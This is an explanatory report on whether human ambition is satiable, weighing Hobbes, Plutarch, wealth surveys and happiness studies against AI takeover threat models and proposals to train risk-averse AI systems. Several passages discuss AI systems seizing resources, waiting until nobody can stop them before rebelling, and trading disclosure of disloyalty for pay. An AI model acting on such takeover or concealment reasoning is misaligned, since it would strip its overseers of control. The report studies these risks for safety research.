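# Satiable Human Ambition and the Voluntary Surrender of Power

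## What it means for ambition to be satiable

An ambition is satiable if some finite amount of success would satisfy it completely. People disagree about whether human ambition is satiable, and the answer affects what a person would do with far more power than anyone has yet held. In a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished ordinary human wants, which bring rapidly diminishing returns, from certain others that grow in proportion to resources. For example, a comfortable house does a great deal for its owner, but a fifth house does very little. Someone who wants to plant as much forest as possible, however, can always use twice the land.

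The gap between satiable and insatiable wants widens as resources grow. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and a little about animal welfare. While the economy is small, she permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the economy is rich enough, she begins to legislate against it, and at extreme levels of wealth it hardly matters how much she cares about animals, as long as she cares slightly. Human needs follow the same pattern. The paper calculates that if world output rose by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of it would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. But if a want grows in proportion to resources, the share needed to satisfy it never shrinks. The paper also cites an estimate that an advanced civilisation could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, with room over time for about 10³⁵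 human lives, and someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would have a use for every star.

The question has become practical because some writers want to raise human intelligence to survive advanced AI. The best-known is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave an interview on the idea for The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) reports his hope that much cleverer people might work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.) That essay favours the proposal, but warns that if only a small minority had access to the technology, they might begin to deviate morally from everyone else. Its sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects objections, several of which its author does not accept. One is that an early group of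 enhanced people might form a cohesive community and concentrate power. Another is that they might be more capable without being wiser. How serious these objections are depends partly on whether the enhanced people's ambitions could be satisfied.

### The basic terms

A desire is satiable if some finite amount of its object satisfies it completely, so that more adds nothing. A host with eight guests wants eight chairs and has no use for a ninth. Diminishing returns are a weaker condition, which means that each further unit is worth less to the person than the one before, though it may always be worth something. A surgeon values an extra thousand dollars less than she did as a student, but she still wants it.

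Bounded utility is a measure of how well off an agent is, by its own standards, that cannot rise above some finite level. For example, a traveller who cares only about catching a train improves her chances a little each time she leaves earlier, but those chances can never exceed 100%. Open-ended optimization is the pursuit of a goal that an agent can always advance further with more resources, such as owning as many stamps as possible.

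These ideas are easy to confuse, and the difference matters because only a satiable desire has a stopping point of its own. The traveller has bounded utility but would still leave earlier and earlier if she gave up nothing by doing so, which makes her an open-ended optimizer by the definition just given. She stays in bed because she also wants to sleep, and a single-minded agent has no such competing desire.

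Let *x* be the amount of power a person holds, and suppose that each further unit requires a fixed amount *c* of effort, danger or forgone pleasure. The person keeps acquiring power until the next unit is worth no more than *c*. To show how much depends on *c*, the table gives the stopping point for four simple kinds of want, at one value of *c* and at a value a hundred times lower. The scales are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is across each row.

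| Kind of want | Value of *x* units | Stops at, if *c* = 0.01 | Stops at, if *c* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable at 10 units | *x* up to 10, and 10 thereafter | 10 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns, bounded | 1 − e^(−*x*) | about 4.6 | about 9.2 |
| Diminishing returns, unbounded | ln *x* | 100 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to resources | *x* | never | never |

When power becomes easier to acquire, a person with a satiable want seeks no more of it than before, a person with a bounded want seeks twice as much, and a person with unbounded but diminishing returns seeks a hundred times as much. This weakens the hope that diminishing returns alone will restrain the powerful, since the technologies that would give a person unusual power would probably also make it easier to hold. A ruler could have fewer people to pay or fear because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, automated security and surveillance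 could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public.

In this report, power means control over resources and outcomes, whether one's own or other people's. It includes influence, which is control over other people, and autonomy, which is freedom from their control. A person can want a lot of autonomy and very little influence, as hermits presumably do.

People also want power for different reasons. Power can be a final goal, wanted for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, wanted because it helps to reach something else. Some rulers enjoy command, while others hold on because letting go is dangerous. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay on what a person in control of a superintelligent AI would do, Seth Herd remarks that most monarchs in history risked death and torture, for themselves and those they loved, if they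 lost power. A monarch in that situation who has had enough of palaces, ceremony and even office itself will still fight to keep power because his life depends on it. Evidence that people tire of the pleasures of power is therefore little help in predicting when they will give it up.

Another difficulty is that instrumental goals can outgrow the final goals they serve. Someone who wants only a secure old age has a modest, satiable final goal. But no amount of savings makes old age perfectly secure, so an anxious person may keep accumulating money for life. A ruler who wants only to be safe from his neighbours may keep annexing provinces for the same reason.

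### Wealth, territory and office

A person can have enough of one thing they seek while still wanting more of another. The three objects of ambition that matter most in the study of rulers are wealth, territory and office.

Wealth is the clearest example of a satiable ambition, at least when people want it for their own consumption, because one person can use only so much food, clothing and housing. The limit is less obvious when people want money to buy influence or outrank a rival.

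Rulers want territory for revenue, security or glory rather than from any natural appetite for it, and the reason determines whether they can ever have enough. Herd traces Leopold II's abuses in the Congo to the rubber trade, which suggests that he wanted the territory for money. On that reading, a king who had lost interest in money should have lost interest in rubber too. A ruler who takes land for security may never have enough, since every annexation gives him a new border and perhaps a new enemy behind it.

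Unlike wealth and conquest, political office has a highest rank. A head of state cannot rise further at home, so the ambition to rise must stop or turn to something else, but the ambition to stay in office can continue. A president who conquers no one and lives modestly may still refuse to leave, and one who retires on time may spend the rest of his life making money. A record of abdications is therefore poor evidence about greed, and a survey of what people would do with more income is poor evidence about whether they would hold an election they expected to lose.

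Voluntary relinquishment is giving up real power, without being forced, when one could have kept it at tolerable risk. This definition excludes many famous departures, such as those of a general who resigns with mutineers at the gate and a figurehead who gives up a title that no longer carries power. Escalating ambition is the opposite pattern, in which rulers aim for more as they achieve their earlier aims. For example, a conqueror may set out to take one province, succeed, and then want the next two.

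### The argument in numbered premises

The case for trusting human ambition to limit itself runs as follows.

1. More power buys ever less of what people want.
2. People die, and know that they will.
3. People want esteem, and clinging to power can cost them esteem.
4. So powerful people tend to stop acquiring power, or to step down.
5. These limits would persist in enhanced humans.

Conclusion: a mind derived from a human one is safer with great power than an open-ended optimizer.

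This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims several authors make separately, and some of them would reject the conclusion or have no use for it.

Bostrom and colleagues give the clearest statement of the first premise. They suggest that, for an ordinary person, the value of extra power probably falls off quite quickly. Suppose people could either be sure of controlling one life, their own, or take a gamble that gave them control of ten lives one time in ten and of no lives otherwise. Most would strongly prefer the sure thing, although the expected number of lives is the same. The example is persuasive, but it mixes autonomy with influence, because people who lose the gamble have no say even over their own lives. A cleaner test would offer somebody already secure in her own affairs either certain power over ten other people or a 10% chance of power over a hundred. The passage also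 concerns typical individuals, and people who reach the top of a state or a large company may not be typical. Its purpose is to recommend spreading power widely, which suggests little confidence in those who hold a lot of it.

The reasoning behind the second premise is that a person with thirty years left can enjoy only so much and must leave the rest to others, so projects that pay off in a thousand years motivate her only weakly. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that once people expect extreme life extension, more of them may become "patient", meaning that they no longer heavily discount benefits in the remote future, because they might live to enjoy them. If they are right, the shortness of life does restrain ambition now, and the restraint would weaken in exactly the people the fifth premise is about.

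Herd, by contrast, thinks mortality contributes to bad rule by making power insecure, since every leader so far has faced both rivals and ageing. Herd expects that a ruler whom nobody could threaten, and who had an honest superintelligence as an adviser, would tend to become a better person over the decades. In the essay's phrase, "secure power probably purifies". The premise is about how much a ruler wants, while Herd's claim is about how a ruler treats people, so they conflict less than they seem to. A man freed from death might become kinder and also take up larger projects. But the two views have opposite implications for longevity. Anyone who relies on mortality to limit ambition should be uneasy about a ruler who lives for centuries, while Herd's hopes depend on the ruler having that long to reflect.

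The third premise needs two more definitions. Esteem is respect and admiration that others give freely, and status is a person's rank in esteem compared with others. A tyrant who wants esteem can't get it by ordering applause, because the applause isn't freely given. Herd similarly observes that enforced adulation loses much of its appeal, and expects most people to prefer an eternity as a great hero to an eternity as a great villain "if they're each equally easy". That condition is demanding, since the heroic course of leaving office may be much harder for a ruler with enemies. Status is also relative, so even if a person who wants to stand above all others is satisfied now, a rival could overtake him at any time.

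The fourth premise is a claim about history, and its defenders usually begin with Cincinnatus, George Washington and Nelson Mandela. It covers two different behaviours, ceasing to expand and giving up power. A ruler who stops expanding but dies in office after forty years has done only the first. Because the premise is about a tendency, admired individuals show only that the behaviour is possible. Supporting it requires some count of how often rulers with a real choice have given power up. The premise also doesn't follow from the first three alone. They supply reasons for stopping, but a ruler may have stronger reasons for going on, such as the danger of leaving.

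In the fifth premise, enhancement means using technology to greatly increase a person's intelligence, lifespan or control over their own mind. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on raising intelligence through brain-computer interfaces, is the closest thing to a defence of this premise. It argues that people's values become more stable as their introspection and intelligence increase, because people who understand their own motives are better able to keep them from drifting. It concedes that ordinary people are bad at this, citing those who have newly gained power. Even if the main claim is correct, it doesn't establish what the argument requires, because stability would preserve an open-ended ambition as well as a satiable one.

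Of these writers, Herd comes closest to the conclusion, putting the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99% if one powerful person gained control of a superintelligent AI and kept it for as long as he wished. Herd calls this a guess made after limited thought. The estimate rests mainly on security, which Herd expects to bring out the goodwill that most people have. Satiation comes up only in passing, when Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone, and the ruler in this scenario never has to step down. A contributor to the companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, doubts that the ruler would act on that goodwill. He could ask the AI at any time to help him grow as a person, but the contributor thinks most people "just wouldn't think to make such a request" and would go back to the superyacht. Such a ruler would be satiable and might even be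 harmless, but his subjects would still depend on his happening to think of them.

Davidson (2025) disputes the conclusion in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note. He thinks it plausible that future AI systems will live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, because humans fall far short of those standards and current AI models are already nicer, more patient and more honest. In the version published in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, he argues that somebody who decides to take over the world is likely to be less moral than average. He grants that the same reasoning counts heavily against the AI, since a takeover would suggest that attempts to give it good values had failed.

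Davidson, however, considers an AI that people have trained with some success to behave well, while the numbered argument compares a human with an open-ended optimizer. Both could be right, because a satiable human might be safer than a machine that never has enough but more dangerous than one with decent values and modest aims. The conclusion is therefore narrower than a general preference for humans over AI systems, since it applies only when the AI is an open-ended optimizer and the human is not.

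## Diminishing returns and the wish for more

The first premise in the case for satiable ambition is that each increase in power gives people less of what they want than the one before. Even if this is true, people may never stop wanting more. A ruler who places little value on an extra province may not risk his throne for it, but he will probably accept it as a gift. Economists distinguish these cases by drawing a curve of how much a person values each amount of a good, then using it to work out which gambles that person would accept.

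### Four value curves and one gamble

Suppose a ruler holds *w* provinces and is considering an attack on a neighbour of equal size. He wins with probability *p* and doubles his holdings, and otherwise he loses everything. Assume he attacks whenever doing so raises the expected value of his holdings, which is the sum of the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

If every province is worth the same to him, his holdings are worth *w* and the attack is worth *p* × 2*w*. He attacks whenever *p* is above 50%, however many provinces he holds.

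Now suppose that his holdings are worth *w*/(*w* + 1), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. With nine provinces he has 9/10, or 0.90. Doubling them would give him 18/19, or about 0.947, so he would risk 0.90 to gain less than 0.05. He attacks only if *p* × 18/19 is at least 9/10, so *p* must be at least 95%. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(2*w* + 2), so he becomes more cautious as his holdings grow.

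A logarithmic curve also flattens, but it has no upper limit. If the value of *w* provinces is ln(*w* + 1), a ruler with nine provinces needs a 78% chance of winning to accept the gamble. Without the added 1, losing everything would be infinitely bad, and he would refuse any gamble that risked it.

Finally, suppose that each province counts equally up to ten and that further provinces count for nothing. With nine provinces, the ruler can gain only one and could lose nine, so he needs a 90% chance of winning. With ten or more, he won't attack at any odds. With only four, every province he could win or lose counts equally, so he attacks at anything above 50%, which shows that a ruler with limited ambition can still be reckless until he gets close to the limit.

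| Value of *w* provinces | Upper bound? | Lowest *p* with 4 | Lowest *p* with 9 | Lowest *p* with 99 | With 99, wants a free one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | no | 50% | 50% | 50% | yes |
| ln(*w* + 1) | no | 73% | 78% | 87% | yes |
| *w*/(*w* + 1) | yes | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | yes |
| *w* up to 10, and 10 thereafter | yes | 50% | 90% | never attacks | no |

On the logarithmic curve, which has diminishing returns but no upper bound, a large enough prize can justify a gamble with any chance of winning, however small. A ruler with nine provinces would accept a coin flip if victory brought him more than 99 provinces, and a 10% chance if it brought him more than about ten billion. On the bounded curve *w*/(*w* + 1), no prize is worth more than 1, so he would refuse any chance below 90%, even if the prize were the whole galaxy.

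A bound doesn't stop a ruler from taking safe gains, though. The ruler on this curve would still accept a millionth province as a gift, just as the traveller would leave ever earlier for her train if doing so had no downside. A new weapon that raised his chance of victory from 80% to 99% would turn him from a peaceful neighbour into an aggressor, even though his desires stayed the same.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026) build a safety proposal on these properties in *Risk-Averse AIs*. They want developers to train AI systems to value money and computing power on a curve that flattens quickly, such as 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) with *w* in dollars. An AI with that curve would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. An AI that valued resources equally at every scale would take the same gamble unless people offered it more than half the universe.

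Thornley and MacAskill suggest that a similar aversion to risk is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. This is plausible, since a colonel with a house and a pension has a lot to lose from a failed coup, but it makes his restraint depend on coups being dangerous. They accept that paying AI systems has a similar limit, since it works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such a system might wait until nobody could stop it, so people would lose the warning that earlier failed attempts might have given them. The reply was that an AI could reveal its disloyalty in return for payment, which would warn people without any damage. An ambitious colonel can also wait for a safe moment, but he has much less reason to confess.

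### Whether one unsated want is enough

The ruler in these examples wants only provinces, but real people want many things at once. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that having many wants makes an agent harder to satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a diver whose air supply fails. He fights to reach the surface, but once he can breathe he stops worrying about oxygen and doesn't stockpile canisters at home. If he also wants to make the world better, nothing could satisfy all his wants, because there is always more to improve and he can use whatever he doesn't need for breathing to do it.

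An AI with a thousand goals might meet 999 of them with the output of one power station, then use everything else it could reach for the last if that goal could never be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied. If they are right, the same should be true of humans, whose wants are very complicated.

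Goals that look satiable can also keep absorbing resources. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint one particular car red. After painting it, the AI could use more resources to make sure that the car is red and to defend it against anyone who might paint it blue. Hobbes similarly thought that kings could not secure the power they had without acquiring more.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes the argument into what it calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Survival, better technology, more resources and some other intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom observes that people accumulate far more than they need to live on largely for social reasons, such as status, mates, friends and influence. One might therefore expect an AI without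 these social reasons to seek no more than a computer and the electricity to run it.

Bostrom rejects that inference for two reasons. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. They also take very little effort to collect, since an agent would only need to build and launch a single self-copying space probe, which might in time settle much of the observable universe. He argues that expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if returns fell steeply with each addition.

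Bostrom's smallest example is an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that all 32 met the specification, and then check again, because each test would make it slightly more certain of success. He assumes that the AI has nothing better to do and that the tests have no relevant downside.

A made-up example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the AI begins with a 1% doubt, and each test removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first test is then worth 0.9% of the goal's value, the second 0.09%, and so on. If the AI gives up 0.01% of the goal's value to run each test, it stops after two. If it gives up ten thousand times less, it stops after six. It goes on forever only if it gives up nothing to run the tests, or if the amount it gives up falls as fast as their benefit. Bostrom does expect a superintelligent agent to have to give up less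 and less to obtain resources.

The logic applies to humans too, since it concerns any set of wants added together. But for a human, pursuing a want such as winning a war or completing a merger always takes time and attention that have other uses. Oxygen is an unusual example of a satiable want because breathing takes up no time. Sleep, meals and company are also satiable, but people need them again every day, and they take up hours that could go to the unsated want. So a person may have wants that nothing could fully satisfy and still stop taking on new projects, because the next one would take an evening she would rather spend with her family.

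Yudkowsky and Soares's own description of human altruism allows for diminishing returns. They hope readers would keep improving the world as long as the opportunities looked "easy and cheap and fun". Most people presumably slow down once they don't. People also ignore small enough gains, such as a coin on the pavement, whereas the argument assumes an agent that acts on any improvement, however slight.

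Thornley and MacAskill point out that an agent whose value curve flattens won't necessarily work less hard as it gets richer, because the curve describes only which gambles the agent would take. Humans tend to work less hard as they get richer because they mind the effort. The paper suggests that developers could train an AI to work as hard for its thousand-and-first dollar as for its eleventh. Part of what restrains people is therefore that they get tired, and an AI with the same value curve need not share that restraint.

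Powerful people can avoid much of their own fatigue by paying others to do the work. A ruler who wants another province can send generals to take it, and an investor's fortune can grow while she sleeps. They still have to supervise their subordinates and risk trusting them. Limited attention therefore restrains a person who acts alone far more than one with a competent and loyal staff, and people at the top of states and companies nearly always have a staff.

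Many people with ordinary wants can also, together, have the same effect as one insatiable agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many people try to protect them, because humans also want land and wood. The forest can disappear even if no single farmer or logger is insatiable. A ruler with modest tastes who governs through a large bureaucracy might do similar damage if every department has some use for more territory or revenue.

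Even a real limit on ambition may be too high to protect other people. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes a hypothetical AI that wants only a few solar systems' worth of resources but would still start with Earth, where humans live. Similarly, a king who wants only the lands his grandfather ruled has a satiable ambition, but its limit doesn't protect the people who live there now.

### AI goals that are cheap to satisfy

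The comparison between humans and AI systems can also fail if an AI wants less than the argument assumes. Bostrom claims that a very wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent agent to seek unlimited resources. His claim allows for goals that wouldn't, and for less capable systems that wouldn't find the resources worth the effort of collecting.

An AI that developers train with rewards may come to want a high score on its current task. Developers can grant that using almost no resources. Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should satisfy such wants unless they catch the system behaving dangerously. They compare these wants to hunger, which can drive people to lie and steal when they have no honest way to eat but does no harm when food is easy to get. An AI that already has its high score would gain little by seizing control and could lose what it has.

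This idea may fail if even one of an AI's wants remains unsatisfied. Suppose that nine-tenths of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and one-tenth is a wish for long-term power. If developers satisfy the wish for scores, the system may act almost entirely on the wish for power. Supporters of the approach accept this, and they also doubt that the approach would work on systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Thornley and MacAskill compare small payments to AI systems with the expensive wine a dictator gives his generals, which may reduce their desire for a coup and adds little to their ability to stage one. But the wine would not satisfy a general who wants to be president, and he would keep plotting.

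*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can give an AI a bounded want. The researchers wrote short first-person descriptions of a character who prefers modest, reliable pay to long shots, together with the same curve that Thornley and MacAskill use. They then trained four language models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, to behave as though they always had the description in front of them. The tests offered choices between imaginary gambles. In one, the model could take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and would lose $70,000 if the gamble it chose failed. An agent that cares only about the average result chooses the gamble with the larger prize, while an agent with the bounded curve chooses the one with the smaller prize.

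The results were uneven. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for instance by describing the odds in words or making the model act through a software tool, the best of their Qwen models still made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original questions. In the Gemma family, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too risk-averse and turned down gambles that the bounded curve favours. As an unintended side effect, all four models came to prefer immediate reward more strongly.

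These choices involve imaginary money, and Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a huge gap between such gambles and a real opportunity to take over the world. Even complete success would only bound an AI's desire for resources, and the AI would still prefer more to fewer. Thornley and MacAskill say it might be better to build systems that don't want resources, but they suspect this would be extremely difficult because resources help with almost every goal and with many training tasks.

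### How much money people say they want

Surveys give some idea of how many people have a limit to what they want, at least for wealth. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money it would include. Each person chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes rising by factors of ten from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

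The two psychologists explained in BusinessMirror (2022) that they used lotteries because they expected people who thought about earning a fortune to also think about long hours, risky investments or even crime, none of which a lottery requires. According to the version of their article in ZME Science, they told participants that every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so nobody could improve their odds by choosing a smaller prize.

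This makes the survey a fairly direct test of whether people have a stopping point. A person who values each additional dollar less but has no stopping point should choose $100 billion, because the extra money is free and still worth something. The same is true of a person whose value curve approaches an upper bound but never reaches it. People who choose less either have no use for more or see some drawback in having it.

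In 86% of the countries, most people thought that $10 million or less would give them their ideal life, and in some countries most people thought $1 million or less would. But between 8% and 39% of people in each country chose the top prize of $100 billion. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* that the answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million, then fell, with very few people choosing $1 billion, and rose again at the top prize. If everyone had a limit and some limits were higher than others, we would expect more people to choose $1 billion. The second peak suggests that a separate group sees no reason to stop, though people whose limit is above $100 billion would also choose the top prize.

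The share of participants who chose the top prize varied a lot between countries. Reynolds reports that in the first of the two studies, which had about 2,000 participants, 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese participants chose it. In the second, which had nearly 6,000, the share ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. The shares were similar in richer and poorer countries, so the wish for unlimited money doesn't seem to result simply from having too little or from living among advertisements.

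A hypothetical choice has weaknesses as evidence. Nobody received any money, so participants gave up nothing by choosing a modest sum. The phrase "ideal life" may have led them to picture a pleasant household, when a different question might have led them to picture an election campaign or a private army. Most were guessing about sums far beyond their experience. Some who turned down $100 billion may have been worried about kidnappers and begging relatives, in which case they would want more if they could hold it safely or in secret.

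Research on risk-taking gives another reason for caution. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, a study of people in Britain and France, notes that answers to hypothetical lotteries predict real behaviour, such as choice of occupation and investments, but less well than a plain question about whether someone generally takes risks. The comparison is loose, because those lotteries measure willingness to gamble, while Bain and Bongiorno's measure ideal wealth.

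Economists who responded to the 2022 survey pointed to older work by Richard Easterlin. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people said which goods they had and which they wanted from a list of ten, including a second car, a vacation home and travel. He concluded that wants grow as fast as incomes, so that people on average always want about two more of these goods than they own. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) found that the earlier analyses relied on selected parts of the data, so in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* they analyzed all 11,865 respondents. About a third wanted nothing they didn't already have, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

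Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods leaves out most of what people might want. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, replies that Easterlin's conclusion depended on the same list, and points to broader survey questions in which only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. This suggests that the limits on people's wants depend partly on the society they live in, so human nature doesn't guarantee that a ruler will have them.

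The minority in the 2022 survey who wanted unlimited money matter more to the argument about power than the majority. They tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they placed more value on power, success and independence. They were also more common in countries with a greater collective focus and more acceptance of power differences. China was an exception, according to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, because it has both traits but very few people there chose the top prize.

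Reynolds reports that the minority were more likely than the rest to say they would use the money on social problems, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an altruistic want that never runs out. Most of them still said they would spend it on themselves. On a measure of values, the minority cared no more than others about other people's welfare and gave more weight to their own interests.

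People who value power are presumably more likely to seek it, and even a fairly mild tendency would have large effects. Suppose a quarter of people have unlimited wants, slightly more than the overall share Bain gives. If they are five times as likely as everyone else to compete for high office, they make up about 63% of the competitors. If each of them is also twice as likely to win as the other competitors, they hold about 77% of the offices. These multipliers are invented, and Bain and Bongiorno didn't ask anyone about running for office. But if there is any such tendency, a survey of the general population will underestimate the ambition of the people who govern it.

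### Whether happiness levels off with income

People may want more than would do them any good, and researchers have disagreed about whether the benefits of money run out. Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, recounts the dispute. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that day-to-day happiness rose with annual income up to about $75,000 and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well past that point. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the problem together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

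According to Fortune (2023), their joint paper covered 33,391 working American adults and found that, on average, happiness rose with income. As My Money Blog summarises the results, happiness kept rising even at very high incomes for the happiest 80% of people and plateaued only for the unhappiest 20%. Fortune reported that the effect begins to run out at about $500,000 a year, but Money attributes the apparent ceiling in the earlier research to a shortage of good data on people richer than that.

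*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. The wealthy were substantially happier. The difference in happiness between the very rich and people on middle incomes was much larger than the difference between people on middle and low incomes.

These findings are compatible with diminishing returns. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, tripling income from $25,000 to $75,000 adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to happiness. Going from $75,000 to $3 million multiplies income by 40 and adds about 3.7. The second step adds more happiness in total, but each dollar in it adds only about a seventeenth as much. Happiness keeps rising with income, but more and more slowly, so a rich person always has something to gain but less and less reason to take risks for it.

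The studies don't establish that money causes the difference in happiness. Cheerful people may earn more, and the millionaires who agree to answer questions about their happiness may differ from those who refuse. The studies also cover only wealth, and nobody has comparable data on heads of government.

If money does make people steadily happier, most of Bain and Bongiorno's participants gave up some happiness when they turned down the larger prizes. They may have misjudged what great wealth would do for them, or they may want things besides feeling good. In either case, what people want can differ from what would make them happier, and how much they will fight for depends on what they want. A person can keep pursuing money that no longer makes him happier, or retire early from a job that would have made him happier.

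Killingsworth hasn't ruled out a plateau. He told Knowledge at Wharton that if money stops making a difference at some point, that point is probably much higher than people used to think. According to The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?*, his next study will examine whether a person can be too rich. He considers control one of the most important links between money and happiness, because money gives people freedom over what they do. A person can have nearly all of that freedom without governing anyone. If he is right, the happiness of the rich is some evidence that people benefit from control over their own lives, but much weaker evidence that they would benefit from power over others.

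## Whether gaining power satisfies the desire for it

If people mainly want control over their own lives, many kings could stop conquering at once, because they already have it. Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus, 14* describes how the adviser Cineas put this to Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece from 297 to 272 BC, who was preparing to invade Italy. Cineas asked what they would do after beating the Romans. Pyrrhus said they would have all of Italy, and he would then take Sicily, which was rich and badly governed, followed by Libya and Carthage. Cineas agreed that they could then recover Macedonia and rule Greece, and asked what they would do once they had everything. Pyrrhus smiled and said they would relax, drink every day and enjoy each other's conversation, and Cineas asked what was stopping them from doing that now.

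Plutarch was born more than 300 years after Pyrrhus died, so he or an earlier writer may have invented the conversation. It still shows how someone can pursue a long series of instrumental goals for the sake of a modest final one. The desire for wine and company is satiable, and Pyrrhus could have had plenty of both in Epirus. His answer to Bain and Bongiorno's question about an ideal life might have suggested moderate tastes, but his neighbours would have seen only his invasions.

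Cineas's argument defeats the plan only if Pyrrhus really wants leisure. Plutarch writes that Pyrrhus was "more troubled than he was converted", because he saw the happiness he was leaving behind but couldn't give up his hopes. Pyrrhus's answers also suggest other motives. He likes Sicily because it is close and easy to capture, and he asks who could keep his hands off Carthage once it was within reach. He looks forward to a time when the enemies who now scorn him will no longer resist. He may have thought he couldn't relax safely while he had enemies, or he may have wanted the conquests themselves and mentioned leisure because Cineas pressed him for a reason.

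According to *Plutarch on Pyrrhus' Sicilian campaign*, Pyrrhus defeated the Romans, crossed to Sicily to help the Greeks there against Carthage, returned to the mainland, lost to the Romans, and went back to Epirus. He went home because he had lost, so his later career doesn't show whether he would have stopped after winning.

### Hobbes on power and security

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known explanation of why a person with modest tastes might never stop seeking power. He first claims that happiness consists in moving continually from one desire to the next, since a person with no desires left could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. This claim alone doesn't imply that anyone wants more power. Someone could want dinner, then a book, then bed every day without ever wanting to rule.

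Hobbes adds that people want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones. A farmer who has eaten today also wants to know that he will eat next winter. Power provides this assurance almost by definition. *Hobbes on Power*, an extract from the previous chapter, defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good".

The last step in Hobbes's argument is that competitors for riches, honour or command try to kill, subdue, supplant or repel one another, so the amount of power that keeps a person safe depends on how much his rivals have. Hobbes concludes that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He says people can want more power even when they don't hope for greater pleasure and could be content with moderate power, because they can't secure what they have now without acquiring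 more.

Suppose two neighbouring kings want only to be safe, and each feels safe when he has 10% more soldiers than the other. No fixed number of soldiers is enough for either king, because each responds to the other's increases. If one has 100, his neighbour increases his army to 110, so the first increases his to 121. After ten such steps, the larger army has about 259 soldiers. If the only threat were a band of 50 robbers whose numbers never changed, a king who wanted the same 10% margin would stop at 55.

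Hobbes's argument therefore fails where the danger doesn't grow with a person's own strength, and it can also fail where a common authority protects people who stop seeking more power. Hobbes accepts this. He thinks that love of ease, love of knowledge and fear of death incline people to obey a common power, and *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth* makes the protection of such a power his remedy for general insecurity. A baker in a town with honest courts doesn't need to be stronger than the other bakers, but a sovereign has no court above him and so can't stop for the same reason. Laws that protect former rulers from their successors would give a president who leaves office some of the baker's safety, but only if the successor obeys them.

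The argument also depends on extra power making people safer, which isn't always true. A king who annexes a province may frighten his neighbours into an alliance against him, and a general who raises a third legion may look like a rebel to his emperor. Somebody who wanted only safety would stop gaining power before it put them in danger, and might even give some up.

Hobbes also thinks that kings sometimes make themselves secure, through laws at home or wars abroad. A new desire then replaces the old one. Some kings want fame from new conquests, but others want ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. A king who retires to his pleasures does what Cineas advised, but much later. So although writers quote this passage to show that ambition is endless, Hobbes allows in it that some rulers will lose interest in expansion once they are safe. He doesn't estimate how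 many.

A desire for safety also can't easily explain why people compete for dangerous jobs. In a passage reprinted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell points out that men fight bloody contests to become tyrant even in states where tyrants usually die by assassination. Hobbes could reply that in a civil war the candidates are in danger whether or not they win, and trying to win may be their safest option. But that doesn't explain why a man would leave a quiet estate to join the contest.

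### Russell on the love of power

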